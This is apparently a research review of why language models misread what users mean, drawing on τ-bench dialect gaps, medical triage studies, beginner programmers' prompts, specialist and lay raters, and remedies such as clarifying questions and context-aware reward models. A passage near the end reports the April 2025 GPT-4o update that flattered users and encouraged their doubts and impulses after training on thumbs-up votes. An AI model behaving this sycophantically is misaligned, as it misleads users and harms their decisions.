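Some of this error comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. A task on which the agent succeeds 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, which would put it in the 0% group and make people appear to do surprisingly well on it. This inflates the error for every group of users, so it is unlikely to explain why the error is so much higher for AAVE speakers.

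Results also differ between groups of people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had three separate groups of participants work through the same 165 τ-bench tasks and found an error of 8.1 points between groups. The two studies sorted tasks differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English is not far above ordinary variation, while 20.3 points is far above it.

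Zhou and colleagues also used a newer agent, GPT-5.2, which succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. When general-purpose models played the customer instead, most produced higher success rates, up to 77.8%. The two studies' success rates are not comparable, because Seshadri and colleagues chose a spread of easy and hard tasks. Zhou and colleagues did not repeat the comparison between dialects, so their study doesn't show whether the gap found with GPT-4o has persisted or closed.

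The scores are probably inflated because simulated users are unusually easy to understand. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulated customers tend to give their name, email address, order number and date at once, where a person might write "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah". In terms of the Bayesian account, they supply cues before the agent has to rely on a default. They are also more patient. When the agent makes a mistake, they often politely try another approach, while a person may write "This is ridiculous".

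If one group gives fewer details or phrases them in a way the agent handles badly, tests with a simulated user who always gives complete details in standard English will never reveal the problem. Changing the model that plays the customer doesn't solve this. With the same agent, Seshadri and colleagues measured success rates of 67.0% to 75.9% across four simulated users on the full set of retail tasks, a spread nearly as wide as the dialect gap.

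The researchers also changed the simulated user's instructions. Telling it to be less polite reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and 6.2 for Indian participants, but raised it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving it an Indian name and a home in Mumbai reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, while the equivalent prompt for Kenya raised the error by 8.6 points. The tests were small, and tasks moved between difficulty levels when the prompt changed, so the individual figures are unreliable. Models trained specifically to imitate users have not solved the problem either.

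Simulation can also give a misleading picture of who causes failures. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with human users. They held the agent alone responsible for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones, and they blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the human failures. The agent may still have been partly at fault in those cases. If a customer writes something ambiguous and the agent acts on the wrong reading without asking, a reader could reasonably blame either of them.

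In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the automatic check for success often disagreed with participants' own judgments. Participants rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check as successful, and 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some participants may not have noticed that the agent changed the wrong item. In other cases, the agent may have correctly refused something the shop's policy forbids, or found an acceptable solution that the check did not allow for. The 11-point dialect gap is a difference in how often conversations passed this check, and the gap in how often customers would consider the result good could be larger or smaller.

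### Medical decisions with a chatbot's advice

Someone who asks a chatbot whether chest pain needs urgent care has more at stake than a customer who can return the wrong lamp. They may also not know which symptoms to mention.

Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, tested whether advice from ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, improves people's decisions about what care to seek. They gave each of 600 people in Germany, none with professional medical training, one of 27 descriptions that real patients had written of their symptoms. Participants chose between emergency care, an ordinary doctor and looking after the problem at home, then saw advice from one of the two tools and chose again. Ada's advice raised the share of correct decisions from 53.2% to 64.5%. With ChatGPT's advice, the share barely changed, from 54.8% to 54.2%.

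The researchers pasted each full description into ChatGPT themselves and showed participants the reply, so poor prompting by the participants can't explain the ChatGPT result. Either the advice was little better than the participants' own judgement, or it was better and they didn't act on it.

Accuracy figures for models working alone are consistent with both explanations. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a review of 19 studies, found that language models chose the right level of care in 57.8% to 76.0% of cases and laypeople in 47.3% to 62.4%. Participants had almost nothing to gain from ChatGPT if its accuracy was near the bottom of the range for language models, but they disregarded a good deal of sound advice if it was near the top.

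In a live conversation, accuracy can also fall before the model gives its advice, because the user leaves something out or the model misreads what the user wrote. Suppose a model is right about 75% of complete descriptions but only 55% of conversations with patients. A doctor could read the patients' messages without seeing the model's advice. If the doctor was also right only 55% of the time, the patients had probably left out something important, but if the doctor was right 75% of the time, the model had failed to use information the patients gave it. The German trial could not distinguish these causes, because it removed the conversation to control what everyone saw.

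*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a small study of health chatbots, looked at what happens when people have to supply the information themselves. It compared a prototype that answered at once and then asked for context with one that asked questions for four turns before answering. Eight of ten participants preferred the one that asked first. One participant described using the other as "trying to figure out the level of information that I need to give". Raters who compare single replies may undervalue a clarifying question, but these participants used the chatbot long enough to benefit from one. The preferences of ten people can't show whether the answers were more accurate when the questions came first.

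The developers had also designed the prototypes to look for the cause of a symptom by default, but many participants wanted to know how to manage a condition, and they had to prompt more to get useful information about that. This is a clear mismatch in intents, though it came from a design decision and not from annotators. The developers found it by watching people use the system, then set out to make the next version more flexible.

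### What beginning programmers leave out

Missing information is easier to separate from unusual wording in programming, because a computer can check whether the resulting code works. Language models that write code learned largely from the work of professionals, so the code might fail because a beginner described the program in different terms, even if the description was complete. It might also fail because the beginner left out something the model needs.

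*How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024) studied 120 students at three American institutions who had each taken one programming course. The students saw examples of what a program should produce from given inputs and had to describe the program in English. They never saw a written description of the task, so they could not copy an expert's words. OpenAI's Codex, a model that writes code, turned each description into a program. The experiment tested each program automatically, and students could revise their description if the program failed.

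*StudentEval* (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,749 descriptions of programming problems, written by 80 students for 48 problems. Codex had solved every problem from an expert's description, but only 187 of 637 first attempts by students succeeded. Students succeeded in another 185 cases after revising their descriptions, but gave up on many of the rest.

Some descriptions were ambiguous in a way that a person might resolve without noticing. Students often wrote that a program should "output" a result, which can mean displaying it on the screen or returning it for another part of the program to use. The tests required programs to return the result, but Codex tended to display it. Descriptions containing the word "return" did better, which suggests that some students had learned to work around this tendency.

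What they learned did not always carry over to other models. When Babe and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the first attempts that had worked with Codex, it produced correct code only 45% of the time. This was partly luck, since a model could write several different programs from the same description. StarCoderBase, an open model, wrote at least seven from one description that had succeeded.

In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024) used the same descriptions to test the two explanations. To measure the effect of wording, they replaced only the students' terms for 12 programming concepts with alternatives, such as "whole number" for "integer", and had two sizes of Llama 3.1 write 200 programs from each version. Some non-standard terms lowered the success rate. Calling a list a "set" was especially harmful, probably because a set is a different type of data in Python.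 But replacing students' non-standard terms with the correct ones did not reliably improve the success rate, so vocabulary was not the main reason their descriptions had failed.

Missing information mattered much more. For each problem, experienced teachers listed the facts a description needed, then checked 303 series of attempts for them. Students' final descriptions succeeded 86% of the time when they contained every fact and 40% of the time when at least one was missing. In one problem, students had to describe a program that adds up a grocery bill with tax. One student explained the calculation correctly but did not say to round the answer to two decimal places, and the program failed until that instruction was added.

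Students often did not realise that this was the problem. Some changed only the phrasing and kept getting the same wrong result. These students eventually succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 72% for everyone else. Live users can repair a misunderstanding only if they can tell what caused it, and they can't always tell from a wrong result.

The evidence against wording as the cause of failure is stronger than the evidence for missing information. Lucchetti and colleagues tested the effect of wording directly by changing it. They did not add missing facts to otherwise identical descriptions, and students who left facts out may have written worse descriptions in other ways too. The teachers also based their lists partly on what successful descriptions contained, so some link between the listed facts and success was almost inevitable. Still, adding a single fact turned a failure into a success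 in many cases, which makes the evidence for missing information hard to dismiss.

A few complete descriptions failed because the model misread them. One asked for the total mass of the planets in a list that also contained other objects. The list was called "planets", and the model took "if the key is a planet" to mean anything in the list. A different name for the list might have helped the student, but better technical vocabulary would not have.

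These students were proficient in English and attended selected American institutions, so the result may not hold for people who write in another dialect or are still learning the language. The newest models tested date from 2024, and a more capable model might infer more of what a beginner leaves out. The students could also see that the grocery bill should come to 15.44, but the model received only their description. A coding assistant given the same examples might have worked out the rounding.

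## How specialists and general raters judge the same requests

A term of art has one meaning inside a profession and another outside it. For example, a model misinterpreted "set" when students used the word to mean a list. A specialist and a general rater may therefore interpret the same request differently when they judge answers to it.

### Terms of art and shared practice

The table shows how this could happen with three invented requests.

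| Request | Lay reading | Answer a lay rater might reward | Specialist reading | Answer a specialist might reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How should I treat acute back pain?" | The pain is severe | Strong painkillers and an urgent appointment | The pain began recently, usually within the past six weeks | Staying active, simple pain relief and a list of warning signs |
| "Is a contract binding without consideration?" | Someone signed without thinking it over | Cooling-off periods and how to cancel | One side gave nothing of value in exchange | In England, usually not, unless the promise is in a deed |
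| "How do I normalize this table?" | The formatting is inconsistent | Use one date format and consistent capitals | The table stores the same fact in several places | Split it into linked tables, such as customers and orders |

Either reading can be right, depending on who is asking. Someone who has had severe back pain for ten years and calls it "acute" needs different advice from someone who hurt their back on Monday. Specialists can also differ among themselves. A statistician asked to normalize a table would probably rescale its numbers, and a German lawyer would point out that German contract law does not require consideration.

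Professionals also leave out of their requests what a colleague would take for granted. A doctor who types "Acute low back pain, first line?" wants to know which treatment to try first in an adult with no signs of a more serious condition. A general rater might prefer an answer that starts by explaining what causes back pain, which would waste the doctor's time.

### Three reasons for disagreement

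A specialist may prefer a different answer than a general rater does because she reads the request differently, knows the facts better or wants another style. Only the first reason is direct evidence that a model trained on general raters' judgments has misread the intent.

Suppose dietitians and crowdworkers disagree on 30 of 100 comparisons. If researchers told both groups what the person who wrote each request had meant, the disagreements might fall to 22. If they then pointed out every factual error, the number might fall to 12, and most of those would probably concern style. When a study reports only the first figure, readers can't tell how many disagreements come from interpreting the request differently, although the raters' stated reasons may help.

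Errors in the answers contributed to 14% of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined in one dataset and 24% in the other, about as often as underspecified requests did. In another 10% of cases in each dataset, the answers were written for different levels of expertise. Zhang and colleagues count this as a difference in style, though it can also involve a guess about who is asking. One dataset recorded the annotators' education, but Zhang and colleagues did not compare the causes of disagreement by education.

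### Specialists judging long answers

For an early study, *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 people with degrees in seven fields, including biology, history and law. These specialists made 260 judgements on 140 pairs of answers to Reddit questions. Each pair contained a popular answer by a person and either a less popular one or an answer from a version of GPT-3. Specialists in the same field agreed about 80% of the time. The developers of WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions using web pages, had reported 73% agreement among their raters.

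Xu and colleagues then compared 50 written justifications from the specialists with 50 from WebGPT's crowdworkers. Specialists mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and crowdworkers 20 times. Specialists gave completeness as a deciding reason 12 times and crowdworkers 6 times. Crowdworkers more often chose an answer because it was concise or specific. Both groups gave ease of understanding as a deciding reason equally often.

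The comparison is imperfect because the two groups judged different questions and answers. The crowdworkers' justifications were also optional and about a third as long, which left less room to mention accuracy.

Much of the difference seems to come from specialists knowing more about the subject. One rejected an answer because it wrongly claimed that blood thinners break down clots. Another preferred an explanation of baldness that covered hormones and the environment over one that offered a single theory. That specialist may have read the question as a request for all the main causes, or may have known that there was more than one. Many of the questions came from a forum called Explain Like I'm Five, a name that would lead any rater to expect a beginner. The study therefore provides little evidence about cases where raters have to guess whether the person asking is a professional.

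### Dietitians, psychologists and lay raters

In a later study, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues had specialists and lay people judge answers to the same requests. Ten dietitians compared answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 to 25 requests about diet, and ten clinical psychologists did the same for 25 requests about mental health. Ten lay people judged each set. GPT-4 also chose between the answers, once with ordinary instructions and once with instructions to act as an expert in the field. The table shows how often the judges agreed.

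| Agreement between | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 75% | 72% |
| Specialists and GPT-4 | 64% | 60% |
| Specialists and GPT-4 as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Lay raters and GPT-4 | 80% | 80% |
| Lay raters and GPT-4 as an expert | 76% | 76% |

The study does not report how often specialists agreed with lay raters, but we can estimate a range from how often each group disagreed with GPT-4. In mental health, specialists disagreed with GPT-4 in 40% of cases and lay raters in 20%. Because there were only two answers to choose from, the two groups must have disagreed with each other in 20% to 60% of cases. The range for dietetics is 16% to 56%.

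Szymanski and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 agreed more with lay people because its developers had trained it mainly on lay people's ratings. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. The gap between specialists and lay raters also equals only four or five requests out of 25. The reported significance level (p < 0.0001) probably comes from counting every rater's judgement separately, although ten judgements of the same request are not independent.

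Many of the specialists' reasons concerned facts or style. Dietitians objected to misleading claims about carbohydrates, and specialists in both fields wanted simple, clear language, while GPT-4 tended to favour more detail.

A few of the psychologists' reasons concerned what the person needed. One psychologist preferred an answer that told the person to get help and develop a treatment plan, because the person probably needed to hear this more than an overview of diagnosis and treatment. Another liked a short answer about obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) because the reader might have OCD and find too much information worrying. These psychologists used their experience to infer a need that the request did not state. The study gives no comparable explanations from lay raters, so it can't show whether they read the requests differently.

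### Different readings of the rating scale

Lay raters may understand a request but misunderstand a term in their rating instructions. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared experts and crowdworkers who rated the same supportive conversations. In one dataset, crowdworkers found strong "interpretations" in 50% of conversations, while experts found them in 20%. "Interpretation" here means communicating an understanding of the other person's experiences and feelings, a meaning a crowdworker might not guess from the word.

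In another dataset, the study looked at responses that experts considered dismissive. In 48% of those conversations, at least one crowdworker thought the response validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. The figure depends partly on how many crowdworkers rated each conversation, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who disagrees with the experts.

Experts can also be much more consistent than lay raters. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of chatbots' emotional support, two clinically trained experts rated how much replies soothed a person or helped them see their situation differently. Their agreement was 0.80 and 0.69, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. On a similar measure, agreement between lay raters ranged from 0.08 to 0.27 across the qualities they rated. The experts' shared training could explain their consistency,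 so the higher agreement doesn't prove that they understood better what the person wanted.

*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) covers questions about abuse that involves technology, such as a partner tracking someone's phone. Experts judged 22 chatbot answers to be perfect, but participants did not rate these significantly differently from the others. Participants were most confident in following advice from a chatbot called Aimee, which gave only two of the 22 perfect answers. Participants rated how confident they felt and how difficult the advice was to follow, so the two groups were judging different things.

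### What physicians want when context is missing

HealthBench, a test OpenAI released in 2025, comes closer to the question of intent. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries helped develop it. Physicians wrote the criteria for grading the answers.

Two of HealthBench's seven themes concern what a request leaves unstated. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that the context-seeking theme tests whether a model notices that important clinical details are missing and asks for them. The communication theme tests whether it adjusts its language and depth to a layperson or a health professional. By these standards, a good reply to the question about acute back pain might ask when the pain began. The answer would also show what the user meant by "acute".

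Physicians often disagreed about whether a reply met these standards. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, each on whether a reply met one criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and because almost every case had two graders, pairs agreed about 78% of the time. But physicians judged 77% of the criteria met, and two people guessing at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. HealthBench's developers reported lower agreement, of 55% to 75%, apparently using a measure that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met".

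Disagreement was highest for context seeking, at 30.0%. Physicians had also labelled some requests, in a separate group decision, by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders split in 28.0% of cases when a request had missing context or ambiguous phrasing, compared with 13.4% when the only uncertainty was medical and 13.2% when there was none. In a smaller set, the rate was 35.3% for requests without enough context and 25.8% for those with enough.

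These results suggest that missing information in a request makes even specialists disagree, but they don't prove that the physicians imagined different patients. The physicians may have agreed about what was missing and disagreed about whether the model should ask or answer first. The labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Since every grader was a physician, the study can't show whether lay raters would have wanted something else.

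*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* describes context seeking as unreliable in 2025, even though leading models' average HealthBench scores had doubled within a year. *MedPsy* (2026) gives newer results for small medical models. Its 4-billion-parameter model scored 79.33 on adapting to the user's expertise, one of its three strongest themes, but 55.33 on HealthBench's harder subset. Context seeking was not among the three. Across the harder subset as a whole, the model's replies were weakest at using context and following instructions. The automatic grader was different from OpenAI's, so the scores are not comparable with official ones, and they provide little evidence about larger models.

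Scores on these themes are harder to find for the strongest current models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.4 beat physicians on a newer test, HealthBench Professional, even when the physicians had unlimited time and web access. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a summary for clinicians, adds that at least three physicians reviewed every example. But a model with a high overall score can still often fail to ask for missing details.

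### Lawyers and programmers

Evidence that specialists read requests differently is much thinner for law and programming. Xu and colleagues had only one specialist in law and one in technology, too few to represent either profession. The legal specialist preferred GPT-3's answer to a person's in nine out of ten comparisons.

*Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) found that lay people were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on lawyers' advice when they did not know the source. Simpler language can't explain this, because the model's advice scored as harder to read. Lawyers often hedge and present both sides, according to the study. A lawyer may hedge because the request leaves out a fact that decides the case, so a lay rater who rewards certainty could penalise the lawyer for noticing the gap. But lawyers did not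 rate the advice, so the study does not compare their judgements with those of lay people.

In programming, raters might have split by expertise over the request to act as a PostgreSQL server, with database administrators expecting a command prompt. But Zhang and colleagues do not say which raters preferred which answer, so the table's interpretations for law and programming are plausible examples, not findings.

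### The risk of overfitting to specialists

Training a model on specialists' ratings could make it misinterpret other users' requests. Specialist requests are a small part of general use. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) reports that about 5.5% of the preference data from Chatbot Arena is labeled "expert," a label for sophisticated requests in a particular field.

Suppose specialists also send 5.5% of requests about "acute back pain". They all use "acute" to mean recent, while 60% of other people use it to mean severe. About 57% of all requests are then about severe pain. A model trained only on data from specialists would misinterpret all of those requests as being about recent pain. A model that followed the majority of all users would misinterpret the other 43%, including every request from a specialist.

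A cue could help, but it would have to be strong. Since other people outnumber specialists by about 17 to 1, a phrase must be more than 17 times as common among specialists for the sender to be more likely a specialist than not. "First line" might be that strong a cue, but the name of a drug probably wouldn't, since patients read it on the packet.

Szymanski and colleagues found some indirect evidence of this risk. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert lowered its agreement with lay raters by 4 percentage points. When GPT-4 judged which mental health answer was clearer, the same instruction lowered its agreement with psychologists from 70% to 40%. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that the expert version may have favoured technical answers without accounting for how these could confuse patients. This result probably rests on only about ten comparisons, and nobody trained a model on the specialists'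 ratings. But it suggests that a model imitating a specialist may choose answers that real specialists would not give to a patient.

A separate product for professionals avoids part of the problem. OpenAI offers ChatGPT for Clinicians to verified physicians, pharmacists and some other health workers in the United States, so any request it receives probably comes from a clinician. This helps only when the request falls within the clinician's own field. A pharmacist who asks whether a contract is binding without consideration may well be using "consideration" as the general public does.

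## Tested ways to narrow the gap

OpenAI's chatbot for clinicians avoids some misreadings by restricting who can use it. A general assistant has to serve everyone, and correcting its prior for a new population only replaces one default with another. Developers can instead change who supplies the data, learn from users, give the model more context or teach it to ask clarifying questions. Few trials of these remedies measured whether the model understood requests better, rather than whether people liked its answers more.

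### Native speakers as annotators

Aya, a project led by Cohere's research arm, is the largest public attempt to change who writes instruction data. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports that the project signed up 2,997 volunteers in 119 countries to write requests and answers in languages they spoke fluently, and to rate or correct existing ones. The project encouraged them to draw on their own culture, history and region. The resulting dataset has 204,114 examples in 65 languages, with only about 2% in English.

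Volunteers who wrote their own requests knew what they meant by them, as Anthropic's early crowdworkers did. But the volunteers were not representative of speakers as a whole. More than two-thirds were between 18 and 35, 68.1% were men, and 58.8% of the contributions came from Asia. At first they could sign in only with Discord, a chat service few people use in some countries, so the project later added Google accounts.

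Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Model*, trained mT5, an older multilingual model from Google, on three mixtures of the volunteers' examples and other data. The mixture with 25% volunteers' examples had the lowest average scores. There were so few of these examples that training used each one more than 30 times, and Üstün and colleagues attribute the low scores to this repetition, not to the quality of the examples. For the final model, they chose a mixture with 10% volunteers' examples and 70% machine translations, largely of English data. Most of what the final model learned about requests therefore still came from people writing in English.

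Professional annotators in seven languages compared the Aya model with mT0x, a version of mT5 trained on an older collection of research tasks, and preferred the Aya model's answers 75% of the time. Much of this preference is probably due to fuller and more fluent writing. Answers from mT0, a close relative of mT0x, averaged 49 characters in the test, compared with 310 for the Aya model.

The evidence of better understanding is weaker. On tests such as working out what a pronoun refers to, the Aya model scored 13.1% higher than mT0x in relative terms. Most of that gain appeared when the researchers removed poor task templates and added new ones, before they added the volunteers' examples. Fluent speakers had written the new templates, so they still contributed to the gain. Adding the volunteers' examples did improve open-ended answers, but this was measured by which answers a language model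 preferred.

The human comparison also could not have detected better local defaults. It used translations of Dolly requests that the Aya team had selected to avoid cultural and geographic references, so it left out questions where a cook in Ankara and a cook in Ohio need different answers. This is a flaw in the test, not in the idea of recruiting native speakers. A better test would use the 250 original requests that the project also collected in each of seven languages, and ask the people who wrote them whether the model had understood what they meant.

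### Giving raters different answers to choose from

New raters can express a different reading only if one of the answers they are shown fits it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied a version of this problem involving values. They asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among four answers to everyday requests, then had 21 language models answer the same requests. The values in the models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

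Developers usually sample the answers that people compare independently from one model, and these answers tend to be alike. On average, only 15% of sets of four contained an answer that reflected traditional values. When the researchers told a model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values, the share rose to 60%. All four methods they tried for steering a model towards particular values worked better with the more varied answers. They used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the five countries.

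Their experiments measured how well a model learns preferences, so they provide no direct evidence that it understands requests better. In one of their examples, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", and some people prefer a reply that mentions faith while others prefer a secular one. Both replies assume a bereavement, so neither would help someone who had lost money on shares.

The same problem could still affect how a model learns to interpret requests. Suppose it gives American football a probability of 0.913, as in the earlier example, and developers sample four explanations of "football" from it. All four will describe the American game 0.913⁴, or about 69%, of the time. In those cases, a rater in Lagos can only choose among explanations of American football, so hiring her doesn't change which sport the model learns to describe. Telling the model to write one answer for each plausible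 meaning would let her choose between sports.

That would not help if she meant a game the model never considered, so she would also need a way to say that no answer fits. Community Alignment has something close to this: 44% of its annotations include a written explanation of the choice.

### Learning from users

Users know what they meant, so their reactions could replace an annotator's guess about it. Developers can collect votes, such as a thumbs-up, or look for corrections in the next message. A correction is usually more informative, because "I meant Celsius" identifies the mistake, while a thumbs-down could be a complaint about length.

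Both signals overrepresent satisfied users. Suppose 1,000 people ask about football, half meaning American football and half association football, and the model explains American football to everyone. If 10% of the satisfied users and 4% of the dissatisfied ones vote, the developer receives 50 votes in favour and 20 against. The approval rate is 71%, although half the users got the wrong game. If 40% of the dissatisfied users then stop using the product, the share of users who want association football falls from 50% to 37.5%. The default then suits a larger share of the remaining users, although the model hasn't changed.

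Very active users have a similar advantage, because someone who sends 200 requests a month can vote on 200 answers. Some also repeat themselves. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) removed near-duplicates from 478,498 English WildChat conversations, which left 384,336.

A developer who knew how often each group votes could correct the totals. In the football example, dividing 50 by 10% and 20 by 4% gives the correct totals of 500 satisfied and 500 dissatisfied users. To find those rates, the developer would have to survey a random sample of users, including some who had left. Limiting each person's influence on the data would reduce the weight of the most active users. Neither step would correct ratings from people who don't realise that the model misunderstood them, like the τ-bench participants who rated failed conversations as successful.

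Training a model on its users' approval can make it sycophantic. In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o three days after releasing it, because the model flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses. According to *Expanding on sycophancy*, the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it despite the testers' concerns.

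People can approve of an answer that doesn't do what they wanted. Someone who asks "Is my business plan any good?" before borrowing money probably wants to hear about its flaws, but may still give a thumbs-up to praise. People also vote before some mistakes become apparent. A cook, for example, can approve of an oven temperature an hour before the cake burns. The effect of votes alone is unclear from this episode, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and it suspected that several changes had combined to cause the problem.

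### Reward models that receive context

A reward model that sees only a prompt has to score answers for everyone who might have sent it. Pitis and colleagues tested whether reward models use context well when they have it. They had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 paired examples in which the better of two answers depends on the situation. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, and the better answer is the one about vitamins if the student is in a nutrition class, but the one about sales if the student is entering a business competition.

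Without the scenario, a model can do no better than chance. With it, GPT-4 Turbo chose the right answer 74.8% of the time, and a small reward model based on Mistral 74.9%. After further training on such examples, the small model reached 96.2%, about the same as people who checked 100 examples (95%), but that test closely resembled the training data. The training also raised the small model's accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7% on a separate dataset built by other researchers, which is better evidence of a general skill.

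Models can also ignore context. When the instructions asked for bad answers and told the model to rate poor ones highly, a model that followed them would have disagreed with people's ordinary preferences most of the time. On real comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the small model agreed with those preferences 64.8% of the time before the extra training and 51.8% after it. GPT-4 Turbo did better, agreeing only 39.3% of the time, but it evidently did not always follow the instructions either.

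In ordinary use, nobody supplies the scenario, so for the Chatbot Arena comparisons Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 guess a context from the prompt and the two answers. This raised the trained model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 could also see which answer the person had preferred, accuracy rose to 90.9%. Some of that rise must come from the context revealing which answer was preferred, but the comparison still suggests that a reward model trained to use context gains little from a poor guess at it. The training reduces the first sum in the paper's error bound but leaves much of the second.

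A person's earlier choices could supply better context. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose answers as each user would. They then inferred a profile from a few of those choices and gave it to the trained reward model. The table shows how often the model predicted each user's other choices.

| Person | No profile | Inferred from 2 choices | From 8 | From 32 | True profile |
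|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.9% | 68.4% | 66.7% | 78.8% | 80.8% |
| 2 | 78.0% | 86.4% | 86.3% | 89.2% | 91.8% |
| 3 | 31.3% | 55.5% | 66.9% | 76.4% | 81.5% |
| 4 | 37.0% | 51.2% | 67.8% | 75.9% | 80.1% |
| 5 | 53.0% | 57.1% | 60.1% | 60.5% | 67.2% |
| Average | 52.8% | 63.7% | 69.6% | 76.2% | 80.3% |

Persons 3 and 4 gained the most because the model's defaults conflicted with their preferences. For Person 3, the default was wrong more than two-thirds of the time, and two choices were enough to raise the model's accuracy above 50%. These people were simulated, though, and GPT-4 both made their choices and inferred their profiles. Real users are less consistent, and a profile of their tastes would not always show what they meant by a particular request.

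### Inferring intent from a user's history

*IntPro* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a person's history to infer intent directly. It keeps a library of things the person has done, each with the intent behind it and an explanation. When the person does something new, a small language model either infers the intent from the present situation or first looks up a few similar cases in the library. To find them, the model writes its own explanations of what the person might want and searches for similar past explanations. This works better than searching for similar words, because people often use the same words for different purposes.

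The researchers tested how well the system could identify why 23 readers highlighted passages in English articles, what scripted characters intended by lines of dialogue, and why people posted on Weibo, a Chinese social network. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model they trained, which has 4 billion parameters. The last row gives the accuracy it would reach if it looked at the history exactly when doing so would help.

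| Use of history | Highlights | Dialogue | Weibo posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 48.7% | 67.3% | 75.5% |
| Always | 45.4% | 66.9% | 77.2% |
| When the model chooses | 51.5% | 69.7% | 79.6% |
| Perfect choice | 57.5% | 76.5% | 85.6% |

The model was less accurate on highlights and dialogue when it always consulted the history than when it never did. In one case, a reader highlighted a technical term to get a definition, but a past record about nearly the same term led the model to infer an interest in the term's history. The record helped in another case, where a character's earlier compliments correctly indicated that "You are really good" was sincere rather than sarcastic. The model did best when it decided whether to consult the history, which it did in only 12% of highlighting cases, 20% of dialogue cases and 45% of Weibo cases. The gains were modest. On Weibo, the model got 12 more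 posts right out of 486 than when it always consulted the history.

The trial was also easier than a chatbot's task would be, because every past record was labelled with the correct intent. A chatbot would have to infer those labels, so one early misreading could lead to others. Liu and colleagues did not test whether knowing the intent led to better answers.

New users have no history to consult. The researchers put records in the library and the training set before setting any aside for testing, so their results provide little evidence about new users. This limitation is serious because new users depend entirely on the model's defaults, which may fit badly in the countries where ChatGPT is growing fastest.

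The privacy risk is also considerable. Someone's messages are already sensitive, and a library that explains why they sent each one is more so. If a user asks when a fast ends, for example, the library could record their religion. Liu and colleagues keep each person's library separate, which prevents the system from using one person's records for another but doesn't protect those records from the company that stores them. Models this small could run on a user's own device, although the chatbot would still have to receive the inferred intent.

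For many requests, the model needs only one fact about the user. A user who enters "Kenya" on a settings page on the first day has told the model which currency and employment law to use. The model still has to use that fact, and the models in CAPRI did so more reliably when told to work out the user's background before answering.

### Rating a question by what follows

A model can ask a clarifying question without knowing the user's history, but raters who compare single replies tend to undervalue such questions. Zhang, Knox and Choi rate a question by the answers it leads to. Suppose six of ten people who ask about "football" mean the American game and four mean soccer. Explaining the American game satisfies six. Asking "Which kind of football?" and then explaining the game each person meant satisfies all ten, so the question becomes the preferred reply in the training data. If both replies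 satisfy the same number of people, the direct answer is preferred, which discourages needless questions.

The researchers trained three small open models this way on short factual questions that people had typed into Google. Measured by F1, the models' answers matched the range of answers people expected 4% to 5% better than those of models trained on ordinary single-reply preferences. The method also improved the models' decisions about when to ask by about 3%. The first result is a gain in understanding rather than in preference, because a reply counted as correct only if it fitted what the particular user meant.

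GPT-4 simulated the users and had access to the answer each one wanted. It gave a useful reply whenever the clarifying question addressed the ambiguity. Real users may ignore the question or be unable to answer it, for example if they don't know whether their oven has a fan. But the small study of health chatbots suggests that some people tolerate questions.

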